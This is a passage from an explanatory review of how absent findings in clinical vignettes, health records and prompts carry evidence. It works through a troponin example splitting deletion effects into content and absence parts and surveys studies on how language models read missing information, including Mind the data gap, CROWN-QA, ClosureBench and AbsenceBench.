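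How much a clinician can infer from a patient's silence about a symptom also depends on the question asked. Peot and Shachter (2013), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, distinguish closed questions, such as "Do you have a rash?", from open ones, such as "What is bothering you today?" If a patient answers the open question by describing a rash, that is some evidence against crushing chest pain, which most people would have mentioned first. This inference relies on an assumption from ordinary conversation, that a cooperative speaker will not leave out the most important thing.

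They turn this into a calculation with two numbers. The reportability *P* is the probability that a patient mentions a symptom they have. The reporting bias *B* is how many times likelier people are to comment on the symptom when they have it than when they do not. The evidence in a patient's silence is then the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{not mentioned}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{not mentioned}\mid\text{absent})}=\frac{1-P}{1-P/B}$$

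For a rash, they suppose *P* is 0.95 and *B* is 5. A patient with a rash then fails to mention it 5% of the time, and a patient without one says nothing about rashes 81% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 0.06. In a clinic where 20% of patients have a rash, the probability that a patient has one falls from 20% to about 1.5% if the doctor asks an open question and the patient doesn't mention a rash. It falls to zero if the doctor asks directly and the patient truthfully answers no, and it stays at 20% if the patient has only filled in a form about headaches. A record that lists only positive findings would look the same in all three cases.

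### When the habits change

A prediction model that relies on missing values can fail when recording habits change, and using the model may change those habits. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, explains this with a model that predicts heart disease from family doctors' records. Doctors tend not to measure cholesterol in patients they consider low-risk, so the model associates a missing cholesterol level with lower risk. Once doctors know that the model uses cholesterol, they may begin to measure it in different patients, and a missing level would then no longer indicate the same risk, a problem Groenwold calls "the curse of knowing".

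Groenwold used simulated data on 20,000 people to test how a model performs when the reasons for missing values change. The outcome depended on one factor that doctors could measure and another that nobody recorded, and doctors tended to skip the measurement in people for whom both were low. A model trained on these data with a missingness indicator had an AUROC of 0.699 on new patients from the same process. A model built and tested with every value present reached only 0.663, because it lacked the information that missing values gave about the unrecorded factor. When values were instead missing purely by chance, the first model's AUROC fell to 0.541, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It still assigned a risk of about 20% to everyone with a missing value, although 34% of the whole population had the outcome. When doctors measured everyone, its AUROC was 0.663, but its predicted risks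 were about 10 percentage points too high on average, because the measured patients in its training data were those doctors had picked out as risky. Multiple imputation did worse than the indicator when doctors' habits stayed the same (0.622) and much better when values were missing by chance (0.663). Groenwold warns that one set of artificial data cannot show which method is best in general.

Whether testing rises or falls also matters. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) simulates a clinic where half the patients are ill and doctors test 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. A model trained there learns that an untested patient has a 27% chance of being ill. A fall in testing generally harmed the model's performance more than a rise, and a small rise slightly improved it. A fall does harm because the model then underestimates the risk for untested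 patients. At the lowest testing rates in the simulation, doctors test only 27% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, so 43% of untested patients are ill, but the model still predicts a 27% risk.

Testing habits can differ widely between hospitals. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* used data from Dali and Baoshan in China on heart patients at risk of kidney damage from the dye used in scans. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was missing for 44% of patients in Dali and 83% in Baoshan. At both sites, untested patients had less kidney damage than tested ones. But the rate among untested patients in Baoshan (14.7%) was higher than the rate among tested patients in Dali (12.3%), so a model that applied the risk of Dali's untested patients to Baoshan's would have underestimated their risk. Part of that difference must come from the patients themselves,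 since kidney damage was more common in Baoshan overall.

Lactate is a starker case. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested the same early-warning score at a second Korean hospital, where doctors had measured lactate in only 321 of 24,359 admissions. About 700 of the 24,359 ended in death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Even if all 321 tests had been done on patients who deteriorated in these ways, more than half of such patients would have had no lactate result, compared with 7% at the first hospital. If the two studies counted missing results in the same way, a missing lactate result, which was so reassuring at the first hospital, meant very little at the second. The score still reached an AUROC of 0.86 there, so it evidently did not depend on lactate alone.

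Nobody has a good estimate of how much accuracy models lose in practice when doctors' test-ordering habits change. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis, found that the AUROC of intensive-care models was 0.037 lower on average at new hospitals, but that drop reflects every difference between hospitals, from the patients to the equipment. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) offers a way to isolate the effect of ordering habits by holding the mix of patients fixed and changing only how doctors order a test. The method searches existing data for the change that would most reduce the model's performance, so it cannot assess habits that never occur in those data.

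Groenwold writes about doctors, but patients can also break the pattern. In Peot and Shachter's calculation, silence about a rash is strong evidence because 95% of patients with a rash would mention it. If a patient who is shy, rushed or unsure what matters would mention a rash only 30% of the time, silence after an open question lowers the probability of a rash from 20% to only 16%, rather than to 1.5%. Peot and Shachter suggest that a diagnostic program could estimate how forthcoming a patient is from the number of symptoms they volunteer, and adjust for this. A patient who types two sentences about a headache gives the program very little information for that estimate.

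## What does a deletion effect add together?

An evaluator who deletes a finding breaks the usual link between missing information and the patient's condition more thoroughly than a shy patient does. The evaluator deletes a troponin result because the experiment requires it, regardless of what the result was or how ill the patient is. The model receives only the shortened text, so if it has learned from ordinary records what a missing troponin result tends to mean, it may make the same inference here, even though the deletion has nothing to do with the patient.

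### Two mechanisms behind one gap

A deletion experiment therefore involves two missingness mechanisms. The actual mechanism is the evaluator's editing, and the assumed mechanism is whatever process the model treats as the source of the text. The two can differ completely, and a prompt shortened without notice doesn't show which one applies.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, study what happens when the patients and their outcomes stay the same but the process that hides values changes. By October 2021, about 79% of American adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine, yet one healthcare provider had vaccination records for only 40.5% of the 121,329 adults it had tested for the disease. Many of the others had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump, and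 a model trained on the old records could misinterpret the new ones. Deleting information from a prompt deliberately causes the same kind of shift.

Marking missing values sometimes solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best predictor stays the same when the pattern of missing values shifts, provided that every missing value is marked and that values go missing by chance or depending only on features that are always recorded. Without markers, a linear predictor fitted before the shift can do arbitrarily worse after it than guessing the average every time. Silent deletion removes the marker along with the value. But a marker would not be enough for troponin, because doctors order the test partly on suspicions they don't record. A reader who has learned that "not measured" means "the doctor wasn't worried" will draw the same conclusion when an evaluator deletes a result and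 writes "not measured" in its place.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) discuss a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. The survivor must then be a or c, but whether a's chance of living has risen from one third to one half depends on how the jailer chooses a name when both b and c will die. If he chooses at random, a's chance is still one third. If he names b whenever he truthfully can, a's chance is one half, and hearing him name c would have meant that a was certain to die.

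A listener can safely ignore how the jailer chooses what to say only if every situation that fits the message was equally likely to produce it. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely. A vignette without a troponin result would meet it only if the result were missing equally often for patients with and without heart attacks. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the mistake to using too simple a set of possibilities, rather than to updating on the message, and proposes rules for cases where nobody knows how the message was chosen. A language model given a shortened vignette is in this situation.

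### Content and absence

Let *p* be the probability of a particular answer, such as "heart attack". To separate what a finding conveys from what its absence conveys, we need a third prompt between the full one and the silently shortened one. It states that someone did the test but that the result is unknown. Subtracting its probability and adding it back gives

$$\underbrace{p_{full}-p_{silent}}_{\text{deletion effect}}=\underbrace{(p_{full}-p_{unknown})}_{\text{content effect}}+\underbrace{(p_{unknown}-p_{silent})}_{\text{absence effect}}$$

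A positive deletion effect means that including the detail raises the probability. The equation is algebra, so it holds for any reader, rational or not. It is useful because of the choice of middle prompt. The content effect compares two prompts that both mention a test and differ only in whether the reader knows the result. The absence effect compares two prompts that both withhold the result and differ in whether the reader has reason to think there was a test.

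An invented hospital shows how large the two parts can be. Its readers are ideal Bayesians, who know how often everything happens there and update their beliefs accordingly. Of the patients with chest pain, 20% are having a heart attack. Doctors order troponin for 90% of those patients and for 30% of the others. The test is positive in 90% of the tested patients who are having a heart attack and in 10% of the tested patients who are not. For every 1,000 patients, this gives:

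| What the reader knows | Heart attack | No heart attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 162 | 24 | 0.871 |
| Negative result | 18 | 216 | 0.077 |
| Test done, result unknown | 180 | 240 | 0.429 |
| No test ordered | 20 | 560 | 0.034 |
| Nothing about testing | 200 | 800 | 0.200 |

The risk for untested patients comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{heart attack}\mid\text{no test})=\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.7}=0.034$$

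Suppose an evaluator takes a vignette with a negative result and silently deletes it. The reader assumes that nobody ordered the test, and lowers the risk from 0.077 to 0.034. The deletion effect is +0.042 before rounding, so the experiment seems to show that a negative troponin test makes a heart attack more likely. The decomposition shows where this odd result comes from:

| Deleted result | Content effect | Absence effect | Deletion effect |
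|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.352 | +0.394 | +0.042 |
| Positive | +0.442 | +0.394 | +0.836 |

The reader correctly treats a negative result as good news, with a content effect of −0.352. But at this hospital it is even better news when the doctor sees no need for the test, so deleting a negative result replaces one reassuring fact with a more reassuring one. For a positive result, the content effect and the absence effect have the same sign, and the absence effect makes up nearly half of what looks like the effect of the result.

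The correct interpretation of the missing troponin result depends on how the shortened vignette was produced. If it is an ordinary hospital record, the right answer is 0.034. If someone had removed troponin from every record, whether or not there was a result to remove, the gap would carry no information and the right answer would be 0.20. But an evaluator can only delete a result that exists, so a reader who knew about the experiment would conclude that the patient had been tested and answer 0.429. In this example, the absence effect is exactly the difference between the answer under the actual mechanism, deletion by an evaluator, and the answer under the assumed one, ordinary record-keeping. A slightly suspicious reader who thought that one result in ten had been deleted would answer 0.061, which is still much closer to 0.034 than to 0.429.

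### How the parts can hide each other

The two parts can also cancel exactly. Suppose the doctors order troponin for half of the patients without a heart attack instead of 30%, and everything else stays the same. The risk is then 0.048 both after a negative result and when nobody ordered the test. The content effect is −0.263 and the absence effect is +0.263, so the deletion effect is zero. An evaluator would see no change and might well conclude that the reader ignores troponin, even though learning the result lowers the reader's estimate by 26 percentage points.

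Unsigned measures make this cancellation harder to notice. With two possible answers, the total variation distance in the original example is 0.352 for the content step, 0.394 for the absence step and 0.042 for the whole deletion. Unlike the distances, the signed differences for the two steps add up to the whole effect, which is small here because they have opposite signs. A reader can therefore rely heavily on the finding even when the distance between the answer distributions for the full and shortened prompts is small.

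Testing more vignettes doesn't help either, because it only measures the mean deletion effect more precisely. Of the 420 tested patients, 186 have a positive result and 234 a negative one. If the evaluator deletes every result and averages the signed effects, the content effects cancel, because an ideal reader's estimate before seeing a result is the average of the possible estimates afterwards. The mean deletion effect of 0.394 is therefore entirely absence effect.

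When we measure the parts in probabilities, their sizes also depend on the patient's initial risk. If only 2% of patients were having heart attacks, the same ordering habits would produce an absence effect of about 0.055 instead of 0.394. In log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds, the sizes are the same whatever the initial risk. The content effect is −2.20 for a negative result and +2.20 for a positive one, and the absence effect is +3.04. Liao and colleagues' margin between the log-probabilities of two diagnoses equals the log-odds when those are the only two options.

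The name "absence effect" is slightly misleading, because the quantity has two sources. The full vignette shows that a doctor was worried enough to order troponin, and deleting this fact accounts for the step from 0.429 to 0.20. The gap then suggests that the doctor was not worried, which accounts for the step from 0.20 to 0.034. An evaluator could separate the two with a middle prompt that leaves open whether anyone did the test. The content effect of the negative result would then be −0.123 and the absence effect +0.166, which again add up to 0.042.

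Neither split is the true one, so anyone who reports a content effect should give the exact wording of the middle prompt. "His troponin result is unknown" is ambiguous, since it could describe a lost sample or a test that nobody ordered. Even "the test was done but the result is unknown" works only if the reader doesn't find the missing result suspicious. The definition of a causal effect that Matton and colleagues use assumes that an evaluator can change each piece of information without affecting the others. This is reasonable for the ages and genders of two job candidates, but it fails for a test result and the decision to test. There is no result without a test, and silently deleting the result removes the only sign of the decision to test.

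### Who fills the gap

Most older prediction models cannot run with an input missing, so a researcher who removes one has to put something in its place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, surveyed 26 methods that explain a model by removing inputs and found that they differ a good deal in what they substitute.

The earlier patient with an abnormal ECG, whose risk was 60% with high troponin and 10% with normal troponin, illustrates the main ways to remove the troponin result. The simplest is to insert a default value, which makes the risk 10% if the default is "normal". A second method averages the model's output over the marginal distribution, the troponin levels of all patients. Since 32% of these are high, the risk becomes 0.32 × 60% + 0.68 × 10% = 26%. A third averages over the conditional distribution, the levels of only those patients who resemble this one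 in the remaining features, and gives the 35% that the ECG alone implied. For the same model and patient, removing a high result therefore lowers the risk by 50, 34 or 25 percentage points, depending on the method.

Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional average. They prove that no other way of extending a model to incomplete inputs is consistent with both the laws of probability and the real distribution of patients. A default value would be right if every patient had that value, and the marginal average would be right if troponin were unrelated to the ECG.

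Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal average in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They imagine a model with two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1, whose output copies the first input and ignores the second. Conditional averaging still gives the second input a score of plus or minus one quarter, because someone who knows it can work out the first, while marginal averaging correctly gives it zero. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the patient's real features from the numbers typed into the model. Typing a different troponin value does not change the patient's ECG, so the calculation shouldn't change it either.

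This disagreement is mostly about purpose. Covert and colleagues accept that conditional averaging can make an input look important when the model doesn't use it, and that marginal methods may suit people who want to know how a model computes its output. Conditional averaging is better for finding out what information an input carries. With either method, the analyst chooses how to replace the deleted input and can report that choice.

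In prompt deletion the analyst has no such choice, because text does not need a value in every slot. The model fills the gap itself, in a way that the evaluator neither sets nor observes. For the ideal reader in the troponin example, averaging over the results of tested patients gives

$$\frac{186}{420}\times0.871+\frac{234}{420}\times0.077=0.429$$

This is the same as the reader's answer to the middle prompt. Conditional averaging would therefore measure the content effect, as long as the average keeps the fact that a test took place. Silent deletion measures the content effect plus the absence effect.

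### When deletion equals averaging

Deletion and averaging can agree. Covert and colleagues consider a model that meets incomplete cases during training, with a marker for each missing input. If the pattern of gaps is independent of the patients' features and outcomes, each pattern becomes a separate prediction problem. The best possible prediction from the remaining inputs *x*<sub>S</sub> is then the average over the missing value *x*:

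$$f^*(x_S)=p(Y\mid x_S)=\sum_x p(Y\mid x_S,x)\,p(x\mid x_S)$$

The result assumes that the gaps in training were independent of the data and that the model learned the best prediction for each pattern of gaps. Covert and colleagues note that the explanation method INVASE violates the first assumption. It chooses which inputs to hide based on all of them, so the choice can reveal information about the hidden values. Doctors' decisions about whom to test can reveal information in much the same way.

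Full independence is more than an ideal reader needs. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two targets that a prediction might aim at:

$$\text{MU}=P(Y\mid X_{obs})\qquad\text{MC}=P(Y\mid X_{obs},M)$$

The "missingness-unconditional" target, MU, uses only the recorded values. The "missingness-conditional" target, MC, also uses which values are missing. For an untested patient at the invented hospital, MU is 0.20 and MC is 0.034. The two are equal when missingness is uninformative, as at the earlier hospital where doctors ordered troponin based on the ECG alone. There, if the prompt included the ECG, an ideal reader's answer after silent deletion would equal the average over the unknown result.

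The distinction also matters for complete records. After a negative result, a reader who ignored testing habits would put the risk at 0.027, lower than the 0.077 of a reader who takes the doctor's worry into account. With the result deleted, the reader who ignored testing habits would answer 0.20, so the deletion effect would be 0.027 − 0.20 = −0.173. A negative effect for a negative test is presumably the kind of result many evaluators have in mind.

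There is reason to expect a trained model to drift towards MC instead. Catoire and colleagues point out that a model can learn MC directly from incomplete records, whatever caused the gaps, because each patient's recorded values come with their pattern of gaps. Learning MU generally requires an assumption about the unrecorded values. A model can still learn MC when the gaps are filled with a constant. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) proves that a sufficiently flexible model trained with the column average in every gap can still converge on the best prediction for incomplete records, in effect by learning to recognise the filler.

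These theorems are about ideal learners, and how closely real language models match them is an empirical question. Models do receive text in which a deleted result looks the same as a test that was never ordered. For example, one of the prompt formats that Kobayashi and colleagues tested omits values missing from a patient's record.

### When deletion is the right experiment

The deletion effect is still the right measure of how a model's answer changes when a user leaves a fact out, because it compares the full prompt with one that omits the fact without saying so. The absence effect should be included, since the user's real message will have the same gap. An evaluator who filled the gap with an average, or added a note that the result was unknown, would be testing a message that the user never sends.

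Users do leave facts out. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions people asked chatbots, reports that patients rarely give every necessary detail in their first message, partly because they don't know which details matter. One patient asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests assistants on simulated users with different personalities. In its example with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the assistant met the stated request both times but got substantially different information depending on how much the patient volunteered.

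*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests how a model responds to a gap in the prompt, so deletion is the right tool. It takes 50 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of test conversations about health, and cuts off the second half of the user's last message. A good reply acknowledges that something is missing, expresses suitable uncertainty, or asks a question. A confident, definitive answer counts as unsafe. The cut is crude because it can fall in the middle of a word or remove the request itself, and some of the shortened messages are still answerable. The study therefore repeats its analysis on the cases where a manual check found that relevant clinical information had been removed.

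A reader can also be right to update on absence. Among the 580 untested patients at the invented hospital, 20 are having a heart attack. A reader who puts the risk at 0.034 is right about that group, while one who ignores the missing test result and says 0.20 overstates the risk almost sixfold. Their average squared errors are 0.033 and 0.061. Calling the first reader biased because deletion changed the answer would penalise the more accurate forecaster.

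That reader depends on assuming the right mechanism, and it is easy to guess wrong. Catoire and colleagues studied 678 people who arrived at a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-speed accidents. Of the 121 patients with no record of whether their blood oxygen was low, 40% turned out to have severe injuries, compared with 18% of the others. A missing record was therefore a sign of greater risk, even though Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the measurement when a patient looks stable, which would make a gap reassuring.

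Their prediction models are weaker evidence that such gaps help. They scored each model by the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. A separate model for each pattern of gaps scored 0.165, and multiple imputation scored 0.228. But the better model barely improved on predicting the overall rate of 21.7% for every patient, which would have scored about 0.170.

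Catoire and colleagues advise researchers to state which target they want before they build a model. MC is more accurate while recording habits stay the same, and MU is safer when they might change. The same discipline would help in deletion experiments. For the vignette with a negative troponin result, each of these questions has its own answer from the same ideal reader:

| Question | Comparison | Change in risk |
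|---|---|---|
| What changes if the user includes the result instead of leaving it out? | Full minus silently deleted | +0.042 |
| What does the result add once we know that the test was done? | Full minus "test done, result unknown" | −0.352 |
| What does knowing that the test was done add? | "Test done, result unknown" minus silently deleted | +0.394 |
| What difference does it make that the result was negative and not positive? | Negative minus positive | −0.794 |

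An evaluator who chooses the first question still doesn't know whether the model's answer serves the user. The reader's 0.034 is correct if the user doesn't mention troponin because no doctor ordered it, but if the user had the test and forgot to mention it, the risk is 0.429 and the reader has underestimated it by a factor of twelve. The prompt, the answer and the deletion effect are the same in both cases, so to learn how much harm such omissions do, the evaluator also has to find out why people leave things out.

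## Do language models treat missing information as evidence?

The ideal reader in the troponin example knew how one hospital orders its tests, so it drew the right conclusion from a missing result. Real language models may draw a different conclusion or none, and the size of the absence effect in practice depends on which they do.

A fall in accuracy after deletion does not show whether a model treats missing information as evidence. *MedClarify* (2026), a study of a diagnostic assistant that asks follow-up questions, hid one category of information at a time, such as symptoms or laboratory results, from patient cases. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, then made fewer correct diagnoses. But a model that treated every gap as unknown would also do worse, because it would have less information. Experiments are more useful for this question if they keep the facts the same and change only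 how the prompt presents the gap, or what the gap means.

### Gaps in hospital records

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, gave ten language models the laboratory results of 5,000 hospital patients and asked for the probability that each patient would stay more than a week, die in hospital, or be readmitted within 30 days. The models included GPT-5 and open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The basic prompt left out any test the patient had not had. A second prompt listed each of these tests as "not measured during observation window". Two more prompts added an instruction to reason about why values were missing, one with these markers and one without.

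The gaps did carry information, because a simple statistical model trained on the same patients predicted better when it had missingness indicators. The language models responded inconsistently. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, predicted long stays better with every change to the prompt and deaths worse. For Qwen3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the instruction to reason about missing values raised the calibration error by more than half. (Calibration error is the average distance between the risks a model states and how often the outcome happens.)

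Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their conclusion that larger models tend to benefit from markers and instructions while smaller ones can do worse. They estimated 24 coefficients relating the prompts and model size to performance, and only two were statistically significant, about one more than expected by chance. Both showed the instruction making predictions worse, and neither involved model size.

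In their 2026 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues narrowed the experiment to 500 patients in a coronary care unit. They used Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, to estimate each patient's risk of dying in the unit, based on the first 48 hours of data. They compared four prompts. The first left out missing values, which amounts to silent deletion, and the second marked each one "Not measured". The third included a hint, in the form of an instruction to analyse why values were missing and whether their absence was informative. The fourth included a rule that missing values "reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable", with an instruction to treat them as a protective sign.

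They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log-loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted risk for patient *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. If a patient survives, a model that predicted a 10% risk of death scores 0.11, one that predicted 50% scores 0.69, and one that predicted 90% scores 2.30. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicts 50% for everyone always scores 0.69.

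| Qwen3 model | Values dropped | "Not measured" | Hint | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| 8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| 14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| 32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

For the 14B model, marking the missing values made almost no difference to the average log-loss (0.533 and 0.534), but predictions for individual patients moved, some for the better and some for the worse. If two patients both survive, and the markers lower one's predicted risk from 30% to 20% and raise the other's from 20% to 30%, the average log-loss stays the same. An evaluator studying either patient alone would record a clear effect. Some of the movement in the actual predictions is probably sampling noise, because each prediction rests on only five answers.

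An unchanged average also has two possible explanations. The models may ignore missing values however the prompt presents them, or they may already treat a silently dropped test as one that nobody ordered, so "Not measured" adds no information. The hint to think about the gaps helps distinguish these. If the models already treated gaps as a sign that the patient was stable, the hint should have lowered their estimates or left them about the same, but the larger models raised them. They did so whether a patient had few or many missing values, so they may have been responding to the instruction as much as to the gaps.

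The stated rule improved every model, and Kobayashi and colleagues take this as evidence that instructions can steer a model towards using missing values correctly. However, the rule also indicates whether risk estimates should go up or down, which could help even if the model's estimates didn't depend on which values were missing. Suppose 10% of patients die and a model gives everyone a 40% risk. Its log-loss is 0.55. If an instruction lowers the estimate to 20% for everyone, the log-loss falls to 0.36, although the model still doesn't distinguish between patients. The 4B model was very likely in a similar position. Its stated risks were off by 54 percentage points on average, which in a coronary care unit almost certainly means that they were too high.

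Kobayashi and colleagues have some evidence that the rule did more than lower risk estimates in general. They fitted a logistic regression, and its log-loss fell from 0.579 to 0.518 when they added missingness indicators. The patients whose predictions improved with the indicators tended to be the ones whose predictions improved when the language model had the rule. When the model had only the markers, there was almost no such correlation. A general lowering of risk estimates could produce part of this pattern, since both changes would mostly help patients who survived. Telling the model that most patients in the unit survive, without mentioning missing values, would show how much of the gain comes from lower estimates alone.

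Examples helped less reliably. When the prompt included 50 earlier patients with their outcomes, marking the missing values reduced the 4B model's log-loss from 0.836 to 0.602. The 8B and 14B models improved slightly and the 32B model got slightly worse. Models with medical training still lacked the missing knowledge. Gemma, a general model from Google, and MedGemma, a version trained further on medical data, both did worse with the hint than with markers alone, and better with the stated rule.

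Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MILM*, tested more directly whether a model can use the pattern of testing. They took records from the first day of intensive care and removed all test results and the text of the notes, leaving only which tests and notes there were and when. Qwen3-4B then had to predict deaths and long stays. On one of the two databases, it did worse than guessing. The same model predicted much better after training on records with the values removed, so the patterns contained useful information that it could learn to use but did not use well without that training. On the other database, training on complete records was not enough for the model to use the patterns well, perhaps because the results are easier to learn from.

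Chung and colleagues also ran something close to the "test done, result unknown" comparison. When laboratory results were still pending at the time of prediction, the researchers either left those tests out or listed them as done, without a value. For their specially trained model, listing the tests raised the AUROC for predicting death from 0.795 to 0.803, but lowered it for predicting a long stay from 0.776 to 0.771. So even a model trained on testing patterns gained little from information that a result was pending.

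### Closed-world and open-world reading

Predicting an outcome from missing information is hard because the reader needs to know how doctors behave. A simpler question is whether something a text does not mention is false. Researchers in symbolic AI and database theory have studied this question since at least 1978, when Raymond Reiter wrote about the closed-world assumption.

Suppose a patient's record lists four medicines, and warfarin, a blood thinner, is not among them. On a closed-world reading, the patient does not take warfarin, whereas on an open-world reading, the patient may or may not take it. A local closed-world reading treats only some parts of the record as complete. For example, if the hospital records everything it prescribes but not what patients buy for themselves, the absence of warfarin implies that the patient does not take it, but the absence of aspirin leaves the question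 open.

Neither reading is right in general. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set out when "no" is justified. Write *S*(*q*) for everything the question asks about and *S*(*E*) for everything the source covers. If the source does not mention the fact, the correct answer is

$$y=\begin{cases}\text{no} & \text{if the source is complete for } S(E) \text{ and } S(q)\subseteq S(E)\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

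The CROWN-QA test includes 2,500 pairs of invented examples that differ only in how well the source covers the question. In one pair, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the source shows three titles without that phrase. The answer is no when the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and unknown when they come from the "highlights digest".

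Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, first without explaining the rule:

| Model | Wrong "no" when the source did not cover the question | Wrong "unknown" when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% |

All three leaned towards a closed-world reading, but these figures do not show how often the models would make the mistake in ordinary use. Even the basic prompt asked whether "the observed absence licenses a negative answer" and offered only two labels. A model reading a patient's case is not reminded that absence is the issue, and is usually asked about something else, such as the diagnosis.

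The models did much better when the text said outright whether the list was complete. With the rule in the prompt and room to reason step by step, they got both halves of the pair right at least 94% of the time in this case, but only 6% to 15% of the time when the text just implied it, as with the highlights digest. Nearly all of those errors came from the incomplete half. Across the four main prompts, the models correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time when incompleteness was only implied.

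Other prompts raised that figure but did not really solve the problem. When Qwen3.5-9B had to check and revise its first answer, it correctly said "unknown" for 58% of the incomplete sources, but it also rejected nearly half of the complete ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Min and colleagues also had models write down what the question asked and what the source covered before answering. The models' most common first mistake was in describing what the source covered.

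These results include no human comparison, and the correct answers follow from how the researchers built the examples. Some people might also answer no based on a "briefing summary" or an "activity feed", two of the other incomplete sources. Still, implied incompleteness is the case most like a shortened vignette, which rarely states whether it contains everything the doctor knew. A vignette gives even less help than the highlights digest because it doesn't name the kind of source it came from.

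The models varied more in how often they answered "no" when given real documents. Min and colleagues asked whether a phrase appeared in one section of an official drug label, and showed the models the whole section without the phrase. Without the rule, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered "no" only 25% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 99% for Gemma-4-12B. The same model can therefore infer too much from missing information in one kind of document and too little in another.

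Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, found the cautious error in several larger models. They wrote 320 small cases, each in three versions with the same facts but different instructions for interpreting missing information. In one case, software that has passed its tests may go live if it has also been approved, but the record doesn't mention approval. The model should answer "unknown" under open-world instructions and "false" under closed-world ones. Under local closed-world instructions, the answer depends on whether the prompt lists that kind of fact as complete.

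In 192 of the cases, the instructions could change the answer. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right for 99% of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro for 77%, and Llama 4 Scout for 18%. DeepSeek V4 Pro erred mainly when missing information should have counted as false. Under local closed-world instructions, which treat only some missing information as false, it was right in 62% of those cases, but in all of the cases where the information should have been treated as unknown. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 showed the same pattern. When Belardinelli and colleagues asked for a decision instead of a truth value, these three models requested more information in over a fifth of the cases where the stated rule already required a refusal.

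The models may explain why these results differ from CROWN-QA's, but the tasks are also different. ClosureBench uses formal rules and states in every prompt how to interpret missing information, so a model that errs has failed to apply an instruction. In the harder part of CROWN-QA, the model has to work out from ordinary wording whether the source is complete. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model always treats missing information as a "no", and cannot correct for that tendency with one fixed adjustment.

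### Noticing that something is missing

Other researchers have found that models often fail to notice omissions at all. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly by comparing the two texts.

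The researchers scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few that are still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, at 71 out of 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now. The comparison with added text is more informative. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them.

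Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A model can attend to a line that is out of place, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When they tested this by putting a "missing line" marker at each gap, the average score rose from 67 to 83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40 to 62 for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where each gap is, so the model only has to copy the line found at that point in the original.

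Markers cannot help someone check a document for unknown omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in notes that AI software writes from recordings of medical consultations. A second model, the judge, checks the note against the transcript for errors. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes, each a correct note and a flawed copy. The flawed copy left out a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs, and added or altered something in the rest.

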